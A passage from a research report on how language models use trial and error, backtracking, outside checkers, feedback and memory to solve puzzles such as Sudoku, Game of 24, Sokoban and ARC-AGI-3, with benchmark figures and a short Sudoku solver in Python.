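The model also sometimes abandoned a correct solution. Between a sixth and a third of the failing texts contained a complete, correct answer at some point, but the model kept searching and usually ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

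Li and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Invalid steps and wrong rejections became less frequent from 1.7 to 8 billion, but not clearly from 8 to 32 billion. The rate at which models dropped good branches didn't fall with either increase in size.

The figures for dropped branches are the least certain. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed in only 32% of cases that the model had left a workable attempt, compared with 79% agreement on invalid steps. All the models also come from one family. They had limits of 8,192 or 16,000 tokens, far below the 100,000 that leading models had for Sudoku-Extreme in October 2026.

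### Checking a finished answer

After reaching a complete answer, a model often checks it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what these checks achieve in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every point where a response reached a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next.

More than 90% of the time, a model's next candidate answer was the same as its previous one. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also checked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where one would expect checking to be more useful.

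Even a small gain in accuracy from continuing past the first candidate answer can matter. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, it wrote 29.9% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, and wrong answers more than doubled. The small network that decided when to stop may have caused some of this loss, since it could misclassify an intermediate result as an answer.

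These results also cover only part of what this report calls trial-and-error reasoning. Kang and colleagues counted only what came after the first full answer, but on a Sudoku most of the guessing and backtracking happens before the grid is full. A model could fix a dozen wrong guesses before its first answer and still be counted as never correcting itself.

### Failed attempts stay in the text

After a search program backtracks, the failed branch no longer affects it, but a language model still has the failed attempt in its input. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters by editing reasoning texts on competition mathematics problems. They took texts that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the failed branch deleted,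 and again with a short summary in its place.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has moved on. The gain is probably somewhat smaller for reasoning in general, because they edited only texts that had already gone wrong. Keeping more of such a text also keeps more of whatever caused the failure, so some of the gain may come from restarting at an earlier point.

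The summaries recovered most of the gain in three of the four comparisons. This suggests that telling a model that an approach failed can help it, even without the full text of the attempt. In Sudoku, the equivalent would be replacing a long failed branch with a note that the top-left cell can't be 1.

### When does going back help?

Models' answers are often less accurate when their written reasoning contains more backtracking, but this doesn't show that backtracking causes errors, because hard problems lead to more of both. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations, wrong answers came with more revisiting around the middle of the reasoning. But unresolved contradictions were more common in those cases from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. The later backtracking may have been a response to these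 early problems.

Feng and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing 16 attempts at the same question from each of ten models. For most models, attempts with a smaller share of text spent on reviewing were still more accurate. On mathematics, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when it reviewed more. Even this comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, since a model that makes an early mistake has more to review in that attempt.

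The timing of revisions may be more informative than their number. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 texts by Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with success, while clusters of reversals late in a text more likely meant that further reasoning was achieving little. A model can also backtrack often and correctly without solving the problem, as a small model with no training in recovering from errors did on block-stacking problems in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026).

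There is some evidence that models revise their answers in the right direction. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states without writing text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for several steps, then switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, which suggests that it was correcting a superficial first choice. But the questions on which it switched may have differed in difficulty, so the 34% doesn't measure how much switching helped.

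The strongest evidence that models backtrack in written reasoning on puzzles is indirect. GPT-6 Astra solves 68% of Sudoku-Extreme, which is too many to come only from the easy puzzles in that set. On the harder ones, a solver that could never recover from a wrong guess would have to guess right every time, and the chance of doing so is about 3% with just five guesses between two digits. Astra must therefore either recover from many wrong guesses or find deductions that make guessing unnecessary. Its full reasoning is private, so outside researchers can't tell how much it does of each.

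## How much do outside checks and repeated attempts help?

A model that rarely solves a puzzle can still be useful if it tries many times and a reliable checker picks out the right answer. But a checker that makes even a few mistakes can remove most of the benefit. Feedback during an attempt can also help. On one set of 84 grid puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 20% when it answered directly and 56% when a program showed it which rules its moves had broken.

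### Many attempts and one checker

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives it about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of solving the puzzle at least once in 60 attempts.

The user still has to find that answer among the wrong ones. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

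pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, only about 51% of the accepted answers are correct. For example, 60 attempts contain about 3 correct answers and 57 wrong ones, and the checker accepts the 3 correct answers and about 3 of the wrong ones. More attempts don't improve the 51% because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

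The same checker also does worse on harder puzzles, because there are more wrong answers for each correct one:

| Wrong answers accepted | 20% of attempts correct | 5% correct | 1% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 51% | 17% |
| 1% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 91% |

This matters a lot for a chess move or a shortest route if the checker is another language model, but not at all for a Sudoku, which code can check without error.

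Real attempts aren't independent, because they come from the same model reading the same prompt. Some puzzles are also much harder for the model than others. If a model has a 10% chance of solving half the puzzles and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is 5%, but 60 attempts at each puzzle will solve only about half of them. This is why extra answers helped so little with the small model that Davis and colleagues trained on Sudoku.

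A checker can also repeat its mistakes. If it accepts a wrong answer once, it will probably accept that answer every time the model produces it. This is most likely when one model both produces and checks the answers, since whatever led it to the wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

### Tree of Thoughts

Checking partial answers can save more work than checking finished ones. Yao and colleagues built Tree of Thoughts on this idea in 2023 and tested it with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles.

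Each game takes three equations. The program first gives GPT-4 the four numbers and prompts it for possible first equations, with the numbers that each would leave. It then prompts GPT-4 three times per proposal to rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and combines the ratings. It keeps the five best proposals, prompts for second equations from each, and has those rated the same way. After the third equation, it has complete answers.

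Given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one proposed first step is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. If GPT-4 rates this as impossible, the program drops it and does not generate the equations that would have followed. A solver that writes its steps in order would have continued to the end.

| Method, GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Written steps | 4.0% |
| Most common of 100 written-out answers | 9.0% |
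| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| Any of 100 written-out answers correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 proposal | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 proposals | 74% |

The row for 100 written-out answers also shows dependent attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 100 attempts would solve about 98% of games, twice the actual figure. Tree of Thoughts solved far more games with fewer tokens, about 5,500 per game against 6,700. It cost more ($0.74 against $0.47) because the program sent GPT-4 many separate prompts.

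Keeping five proposals instead of one raised the solve rate from 45% to 74%. This suggests that GPT-4's ratings were useful but often wrong, since a single bad rating can lose the game when only one proposal is kept. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* later found that using a better model to propose steps improved results much more than using a better model to rate them.

### Could models check themselves?

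Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, challenged the idea that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. They pointed out that some earlier studies had used the known answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. When the known answer was not used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89.0% after two.

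In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning problems. Its performance fell sharply when it criticised its own answers, and improved a great deal when a reliable program checked them instead. Most of the gain remained when GPT-4 was just told to try again after each rejection, with no detailed feedback. The improvement therefore came largely from extra attempts and a checker that stopped the process once an answer was correct.

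These findings conflict with the Tree of Thoughts results less than they may seem to. Tree of Thoughts asked GPT-4 a much smaller question, such as whether 10, 13 and 13 can make 24, and used the answers only to rank proposals. Mediocre judgments can be good enough for ranking, particularly if the program keeps five options. Reviewing a finished answer is riskier because a single mistaken objection can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

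The broad claim that language models can't check their own reasoning was based on models not trained to reason at length, and it is now out of date. In the test by Chen and colleagues, o1 was nearly always right about whether a Game of 24 position could still be solved. Models trained to reason also do much of the proposing and checking within a single reply, so a program like Tree of Thoughts is less necessary.

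Evidence still supports a narrower claim that a sound outside checker catches mistakes a model misses, such as the repeated digits in leading models' Sudoku grids in October 2026.

### Rule-by-rule feedback in Pencil Puzzle Bench

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* is the most extensive test of outside feedback on grid puzzles. It draws on 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds from a Japanese puzzle community, and each puzzle has exactly one solution. The test set has 300 puzzles, 15 for each of 20 kinds, including Sudoku, Nurikabe (shading cells to leave islands of given sizes) and Slitherlink (drawing a loop around numbered cells).

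All 51 models attempted the puzzles by giving a complete list of moves in one reply. Forty-eight also attempted a smaller set with tools that let them make moves, run a program to check the board, and start again. The program reported the broken rule and the cells involved, with messages such as "Two shaded cells are adjacent" or, for Sudoku, "Duplicate number in row".

This is more help than models had in Spatial-Gym, where they could undo moves but learned of a broken rule only after the attempt ended. But the messages cover only rules that the current board breaks, so the model has to work out for itself when a legal move has made the puzzle unsolvable.

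The fairest comparisons use the same puzzles both ways:

| Model | Puzzles | Direct | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 30 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

With feedback, GPT-5.2 solved 47 puzzles, up from 17. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved only 4 more, which could easily be luck. Models with feedback also solved puzzles of three kinds that no model had solved directly. Even so, 49% of the 300 puzzles remained unsolved by any model, and the best score on Sudoku was 5 of 15.

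Feedback also can't replace reasoning, at least for GPT-5.2:

| GPT-5.2 effort | Direct, 300 puzzles | With feedback, 30 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Highest | 27.0% | 56.0% (84 puzzles) |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 30 puzzles, even though the checking program reported exactly which rules its answers broke. Opus 4.6 did far better without extended thinking, perhaps because it reasons in its visible replies, as it did on the maze pictures. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, solved only 3.3% with the same feedback and no extended thinking. Models released around the same time therefore differ greatly in how well they use a checker's feedback.

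#### Turns, costs and failed runs

The median attempt with feedback took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the mean was 57 turns and 40 minutes. The longest took 1,221 turns, and one ran for 14.3 hours. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort cost $9.74 per attempt, or about $17 per puzzle solved. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a very long context cost $169.27 per attempt and solved 23.3% of puzzles, or more than $700 per puzzle solved. The true costs are higher because the records leave out tokens from runs that ended in an error.

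At the highest effort, 35% of GPT-5.2's direct requests returned nothing. A time limit on the provider's servers probably cut them off, since they all failed after one to four hours, most between two and three. GPT-5.2 solved about 42% of the direct requests that returned an answer.

Part of the rise from 20.2% to 56.0% may come from avoiding the time limit, because attempts with feedback consist of many shorter requests. If the same share of direct requests failed on those 84 puzzles, about 29 puzzles got no answer, nearly as many as the 30 extra ones that GPT-5.2 solved with feedback. But many attempts with feedback also ended in an error, including 28% of GPT-5.2's runs on the first set of puzzles and 40% on the second. For Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the shares were 50% and 31%, which may be why it gained so little.

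The models with feedback also had more turns to reason in and an up-to-date board to read. I expect the checker's messages mattered a good deal, but the experiment can't show how much because it didn't test models with the same tools and a checker that gives no messages.

### Feedback from a solver

A solver can give a model more information than a list of broken rules. Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026) tested this in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, using models that read the puzzle from a picture. MaxSAT, short for maximum satisfiability, is the problem of meeting as many conditions as possible when they can't all be met at once.

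The solver looks for a valid Sudoku grid that matches as many of the model's proposed digits as possible. It reports the remaining digits as mistakes, both in words and by highlighting their cells in the picture, and the model then tries again.

The researchers used 200 puzzles, half easier and half harder. They compared this feedback with feedback that indicated only whether the model's answer was valid. The models either placed one digit at a time or proposed the whole board.

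| Model | One digit at a time: validity only | One digit at a time: solver feedback | Whole board: validity only | Whole board: solver feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Molmo2 (4 billion parameters) | 2.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |

Solver feedback helped every model in both formats. On the harder puzzles, it raised the number of boards GPT-5.5 solved from 10 to 21. The feedback included both highlighted pictures and more exact information, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

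GPT-5.5's 36.5% is low given how much the solver's feedback reveals. If the solver also enforces the printed clues, only one grid is possible, and the feedback identifies every wrong digit. A simple program could then finish any puzzle within nine rounds by replacing each rejected digit with one it hadn't tried. Some of GPT-5.5's failures may come from misreading the pictures, and others from the limits on each run, which ended after 30 minutes or when the model had proposed the same wrong digit ten times. The time limit was especially tight for models placing one digit at a time. With 50 blanks, a model that makes no mistakes has an average of 36 seconds per digit.

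The MaxSAT solver could complete all the puzzles by itself in a few seconds. Orvalho and colleagues chose Sudoku because it let them study errors in a controlled setting.

### Keeping lessons from earlier attempts

In all these set-ups, the model keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) proposed a way to carry lessons forward. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change.

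In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to new puzzles of the same kind. One model attempts a batch of training puzzles. Another compares the successes with the failures and writes two lists, one of useful strategies and one of common mistakes. Later attempts start with the best entries, and the lists are revised after each batch. The researchers then freeze the lists and test the model on puzzles it hasn't seen.

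With these lists, GPT-OSS 120B improved from 56.0% to 80.7% on ZebraLogic and from 26.3% to 52.0% on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. It improved much less on mazes, from 60.7% to 64.9%, and a method that retrieved useful past attempts did slightly better, at 66.7%. This may be because knowing the layout of one maze doesn't help with the next, and the model may already have known the general advice.

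The largest gains came on physics puzzles, where the model must place a ball to set off the right chain of collisions. On the two hardest levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% and 20% of puzzles when it could run experiments but kept no lessons, and 83% and 96% with the lists of lessons. GPT-6 Astra solved 6% and 0% unaided, and 100% and 76% with the lists.

One catapult puzzle shows how a lesson guides the search. The target was at position 3.50. The model started with the drop height recommended in its list of lessons, and the projectile landed too far away, at 4.78. The model then changed the height by half a unit, and the projectile landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. According to the list, small adjustments fail when the landing point jumps like this, and the midpoint should be tried instead. The model tried the midpoint, and the projectile landed at 3.29, which was close enough.

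Chandra and colleagues also varied how much feedback Sonnet 4.6 received during the test. Averaged over the two levels, it solved 19% with the lists alone, 45% with the lists and extended reasoning, 90% when it also learned whether each try had succeeded, and 91% with full information from the simulator. Learning only whether each try had succeeded was therefore almost as useful as full information, as long as the model already had good advice on what to try next.

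Models don't always write useful lessons. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has them play an obscure board game repeatedly while keeping notes, and counts how many of 21 objectives they reach. Early models barely improved with practice. An outside audit in July 2026 found that their notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of strategy. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

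### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

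Trial and error matters more in an unfamiliar game than in Sudoku. Sudoku's rules are all given, so a solver can in principle work out anything a checker would report. In an unfamiliar game, a failed move may be the only way to learn what a wall or a coloured block does, and a model that doesn't retain the result has to make the same mistake again.

The standard test program for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. In July, OpenAI found that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the program kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens (*How enabling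 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so the tripling is their combined effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach to keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize has since begun to publish two scores. In the Standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter version keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

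| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Fable 5.2's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the version, but the score is too high to be the Standard version's. The same list has Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Many smaller or cheaper models still score far lower, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

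GPT-6 Astra's scores show that memory can replace much repeated reasoning. In the Standard version, the model scored from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to none. At maximum effort, the adapter also cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. Without its earlier reasoning, the model apparently had to spend much of its effort working out the game again.

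Feng, Kempe and colleagues found that deleting a failed branch improves a model's reasoning on mathematics. The apparent conflict with these results probably arises because a wrong move in an unknown game is evidence about its rules, while a wrong turn in a mathematics problem often adds no information beyond the problem itself. Compaction also replaces old text with a summary, and summaries worked nearly as well as deletion in the mathematics tests.

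More elaborate programs around a model can raise its score further, but not every addition helps. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry whose framework could generate several candidate actions and have an arbiter choose among them, but the entry's best run had both features turned off.

### When the model may write a solver

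A model that can write and run code doesn't have to search in its own text. The main part of a Sudoku solver is only a few lines of Python:

```python
def solve(grid):
    blanks = [(r, c) for r in range(9) for c in range(9)
              if grid[r][c] == 0]
    if not blanks:
        return True
    r, c = min(blanks, key=lambda cell: len(options(grid, *cell)))
    for digit in options(grid, r, c):
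        grid[r][c] = digit
        if solve(grid):
            return True
    grid[r][c] = 0
    return False
```

Here `options` lists a cell's candidates, and the program guesses and backtracks as described in the first section. It never skips a branch or returns to the wrong grid, the mistakes language models make when they backtrack in writing.

When a model writes a program to do the search, it still has to copy the clues correctly and state the rules. For an ordinary Sudoku or maze, that is much easier than searching, so a solved puzzle is mainly evidence that the model can program competently. For a Sudoku with unfamiliar rules, turning those rules into code may be the hard part. If the model misunderstands a rule, the program will search correctly but return a wrong answer, so the model still needs to test it, ideally on an example with a known solution. In chess, a short program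 can list the legal moves and search a few moves ahead, but it also needs a way to judge the positions it reaches.

This is why MazeBench forbids tools and Epoch AI's chess test gives the model no engine. Scores with and without code measure different abilities, even on the same puzzles.

In games with unknown rules, the model has to revise its program as it learns. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, and it built tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added solvers for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened. With this script as the checker, it applied trial and error to the program's model of the game instead of to individual moves.

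Smaller models can work this way too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that runs offline on limited hardware. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Several agents write programs for the rule and test them separately, and another agent reviews and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its guesses with short runs of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The best entries scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the scores don't show how much writing code contributed.

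## What changes when the puzzle is a picture or the answer is a video?

A solver that works from a picture has to read the board before it can try anything, and any misreading carries over into every later step. Leading models now read clearly drawn grids well, and their main weakness here is planning. Many smaller models still can't reliably identify a piece's row and column. Video generators can solve some very small mazes and puzzles, but the models that researchers have examined closely determine the route before any frame of the video is clear. A video in which a marker tries a path and turns back is therefore weak evidence of search.

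### Separating seeing from searching

As with the misread pictures in MazeBench, rechecking a route doesn't expose a reading error, because the model compares the route with its own faulty copy of the maze. Backtracking can't fix the error either, since the model may search every branch of that same faulty copy.

To find out how much of a failure comes from reading, researchers give a model the same boards as pictures and as text, as in the earlier comparison with two Claude models. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, call the difference the visual cost:

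visual cost = accuracy with text − accuracy with pictures

If a model solves 80% of boards from text and 30% from pictures, switching to pictures lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points. Its failures on the 20% of boards it can't solve from text have some other cause.

A model that reads images badly may still show only a small drop in accuracy when puzzles are given as pictures instead of text. If it solves 2% of puzzles from text, its accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points. The drop is therefore most informative on puzzles that the model can usually solve from text.

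### GridProbe

Zhang and colleagues built the GridProbe benchmark around Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible. This limits trial and error on the board, so a model has to work out the consequences of a risky push before making it. The benchmark also includes mazes, where the player can always walk back.

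Four probes test the abilities that a solution depends on:

- **Recognition:** name the object in a marked cell.
- **Localization:** give the row and column of a marked cell.
- **Single-step prediction:** say where one move will take the player, and whether the player walks, pushes a box or is blocked.
- **State tracking:** give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.

The models also had to solve 225 whole Sokoban levels, each with one to three boxes. They either gave the full solution in one reply or played interactively, making up to three moves at a time and then seeing the new board. Each entry below gives the percentage of levels solved with pictures, then with text. The last two columns are for interactive play.

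| Model | Localization (Sokoban) | Single step (Sokoban) | Sokoban solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 81.3 / 85.3 | 99.6 / 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 83.3 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 | 46.7 / 84.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 81.2 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 32.0 / 14.2 |
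| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 30.0 | 0.4 / 5.3 | 8.9 / 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 / 24.6 | 20.7 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 5.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 / 4.2 | 19.7 / 20.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 4.0 |

Zhang and colleagues identified one main weakness in each model. If a model predicted single steps poorly even from text, they judged that its main weakness was applying the rules. If it passed that test but lost accuracy with pictures, both on the simple reading probes and in interactive play, they judged that its main weakness was perception. They attributed the remaining failures to planning.

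GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash got the planning label by elimination, but other results support it. When GPT-6.1 had to give its solution in a single reply, it solved 78.7% of one-box levels and 45.3% of three-box levels from pictures, and 77.3% and 53.3% from text. The two models failed 140 interactive attempts with pictures and text combined, and 131 of those ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. Losing track of the board probably doesn't explain these failures, because the models saw it again after at most three moves.

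Even these models' accuracy depends on how the picture is drawn. On maze boards with flat colours and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 located 43.3% of cells correctly. Printing row and column numbers along the border raised this to 88.8%.

#### Counting rows and columns

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was the only model with the perception label, and its main difficulty was counting cells. Adding numbers along the borders of Sokoban pictures raised its localization score from 23.3% to 75.4%, so it was much better at reading printed coordinates than at working them out. Without the border numbers, its accuracy was 40.4% on 6×6 boards and 8.8% on 12×12 boards.

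The miscounting affected the model's later answers. In 78% of the cases where it wrongly predicted the result of a move from a picture, it had also given the wrong starting position, so it was applying the rules to the wrong part of the board.

This model read images equally poorly in Sokoban and in mazes, but switching from text to images lowered its scores by different amounts. In one-reply Sokoban, its score fell by only 7.6 points, because it solved just 8.9% of levels from text. In interactive mazes, where planning is easier, its score fell by 37.7 points.

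#### Knowing a rule and using it

The other four models performed close to chance at predicting the result of a single step, even when the board was given as text. When Zhang and colleagues removed the board and described only the two cells ahead of the player, three of these models predicted the result correctly 89% to 98% of the time. They could apply the rules but couldn't find the relevant cells on the board. "Rule application" therefore includes errors in reading the board, which also occur with text.

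Written reasoning seems to make a large difference here. Qwen3-8B, a text-only relative of these models, correctly answered 85.7% of the questions about a single Sokoban move with reasoning on and 22.3% with it off.

Feedback can make up for poor predictions. InternVL3.5-8B was near chance at predicting a single maze move from text, but it solved 65.8% of text mazes interactively, compared with 28.4% in one reply. If it moves into a wall, the feedback shows that its position hasn't changed, and it can try another direction. This approach works less well in Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the model solved 5.3% of those puzzles.

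### Training only the vision module

The diagnoses are more convincing because Zhang and colleagues tested them by training a model. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 20,000 exercises in reading boards, such as naming the contents of a cell or copying out the grid, none of which involved making a move. They updated only the part of the network that processes pictures, not the language model.

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, pictures only | Before | After |
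|---|---|---|
| Localization, Sokoban | 23.3% | 90.8% |
| Single-step prediction, Sokoban | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| State tracking, Sokoban | 43.1% | 67.9% |
| Sokoban solved interactively | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| Mazes solved in one reply | 13.8% | 67.1% |

The training boards included no mazes, so the model had learned to read grids in general. Since its language model hadn't changed, it must already have been able to find many of these routes but had been misreading the boards. The training didn't improve its planning, though. About 155 of its 225 interactive Sokoban attempts ended in an unsolvable position, as many as before.

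After training, the model solved more mazes from pictures (67.1%) than from text (52.0%). Models can misread text too, because they have to count characters to find a cell in a text grid. This one had located only 77.5% of cells correctly in text mazes. Text scores are therefore an imperfect baseline for measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it works from pictures.

The same exercises didn't help a model with a different weakness. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reached 100% on localization after similar training, but its single-step score on pictures stayed at 20.7%. Separate training on the rules raised its single-step score on text to 98.7%. With both kinds of training, it reached 84.3% on pictures but still solved no Sokoban levels, because it couldn't keep track of several moves in a row.

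Training on complete solutions worked worst. After Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was trained on 8,000 levels with a solver's answers, its score on text-based interactive Sokoban fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. It made more moves per turn and got stuck more often. It seems to have learned to produce answers that look like solutions without learning how to solve the levels.

### Learning what a switch does

Models already have the rules in GridProbe, but *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested whether they could discover rules from pictures. It used 50 mazes with different combinations of keys, doors, switches and gates. The prompt listed the possible actions and the goal but didn't explain what any object did. It showed the current maze and the three previous steps, with a short record of earlier events such as picking up a key.

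A model can guess from experience that a key opens a door of the same colour. A switch looks like a circle on the floor and opens a gate elsewhere in the maze when the player stands on it and uses the "toggle" action. A model can learn what the switch does only by trying it and noticing the change in the picture.

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch. Together they solved 18 in 100 attempts, compared with 6 in 150 for three older models.

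Both models kept treating the switch and gate as more familiar objects. Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and tried 66 times to toggle gates as if they were doors, which had no effect. It never toggled a switch while standing on it. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up switches 108 times. It also tried 570 times to pick up a key while standing in the next cell, which is how keys work in a well-known set of similar mazes. This version required standing on the key, and Opus 5.5 tried that only 7 times.

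This is trial and error, but the model doesn't drop candidates that fail. In Opus 5.5's failed attempts, 59% of the last 30 actions changed nothing. The set-up may have made this worse, because each request started without the model's earlier reasoning. Discarding that reasoning also greatly reduced models' performance on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers didn't test a longer history, so the failures could come from a lack of memory as well as poor inference.

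The low scores also reflect the researchers' decision to use pictures alone in the main test, which made it harder. They wanted models to work out the effects of their actions by comparing images. In earlier trials, they compared 12 set-ups using the older models and 15 other mazes. The models succeeded in 5 of 45 attempts with the picture alone, and in 27 of 45 when they also received a text description of the current state.

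Explaining how each object worked didn't help in those trials, where the models succeeded 25 times with the explanation and 27 times without it. The older models may therefore have failed because they had trouble using the rules as well as discovering them. Repeating the switch mazes with Astra and a one-sentence explanation of the switch would show which of these problems it has. The study used only one unfamiliar kind of object and had no human players for comparison.

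The models did better in the trials when they acted in smaller steps. They succeeded 27 times when they chose one action at a time, 20 times when they planned several, and 11 times when they had to give the whole plan at once.

### Does longer reasoning or drawing help?

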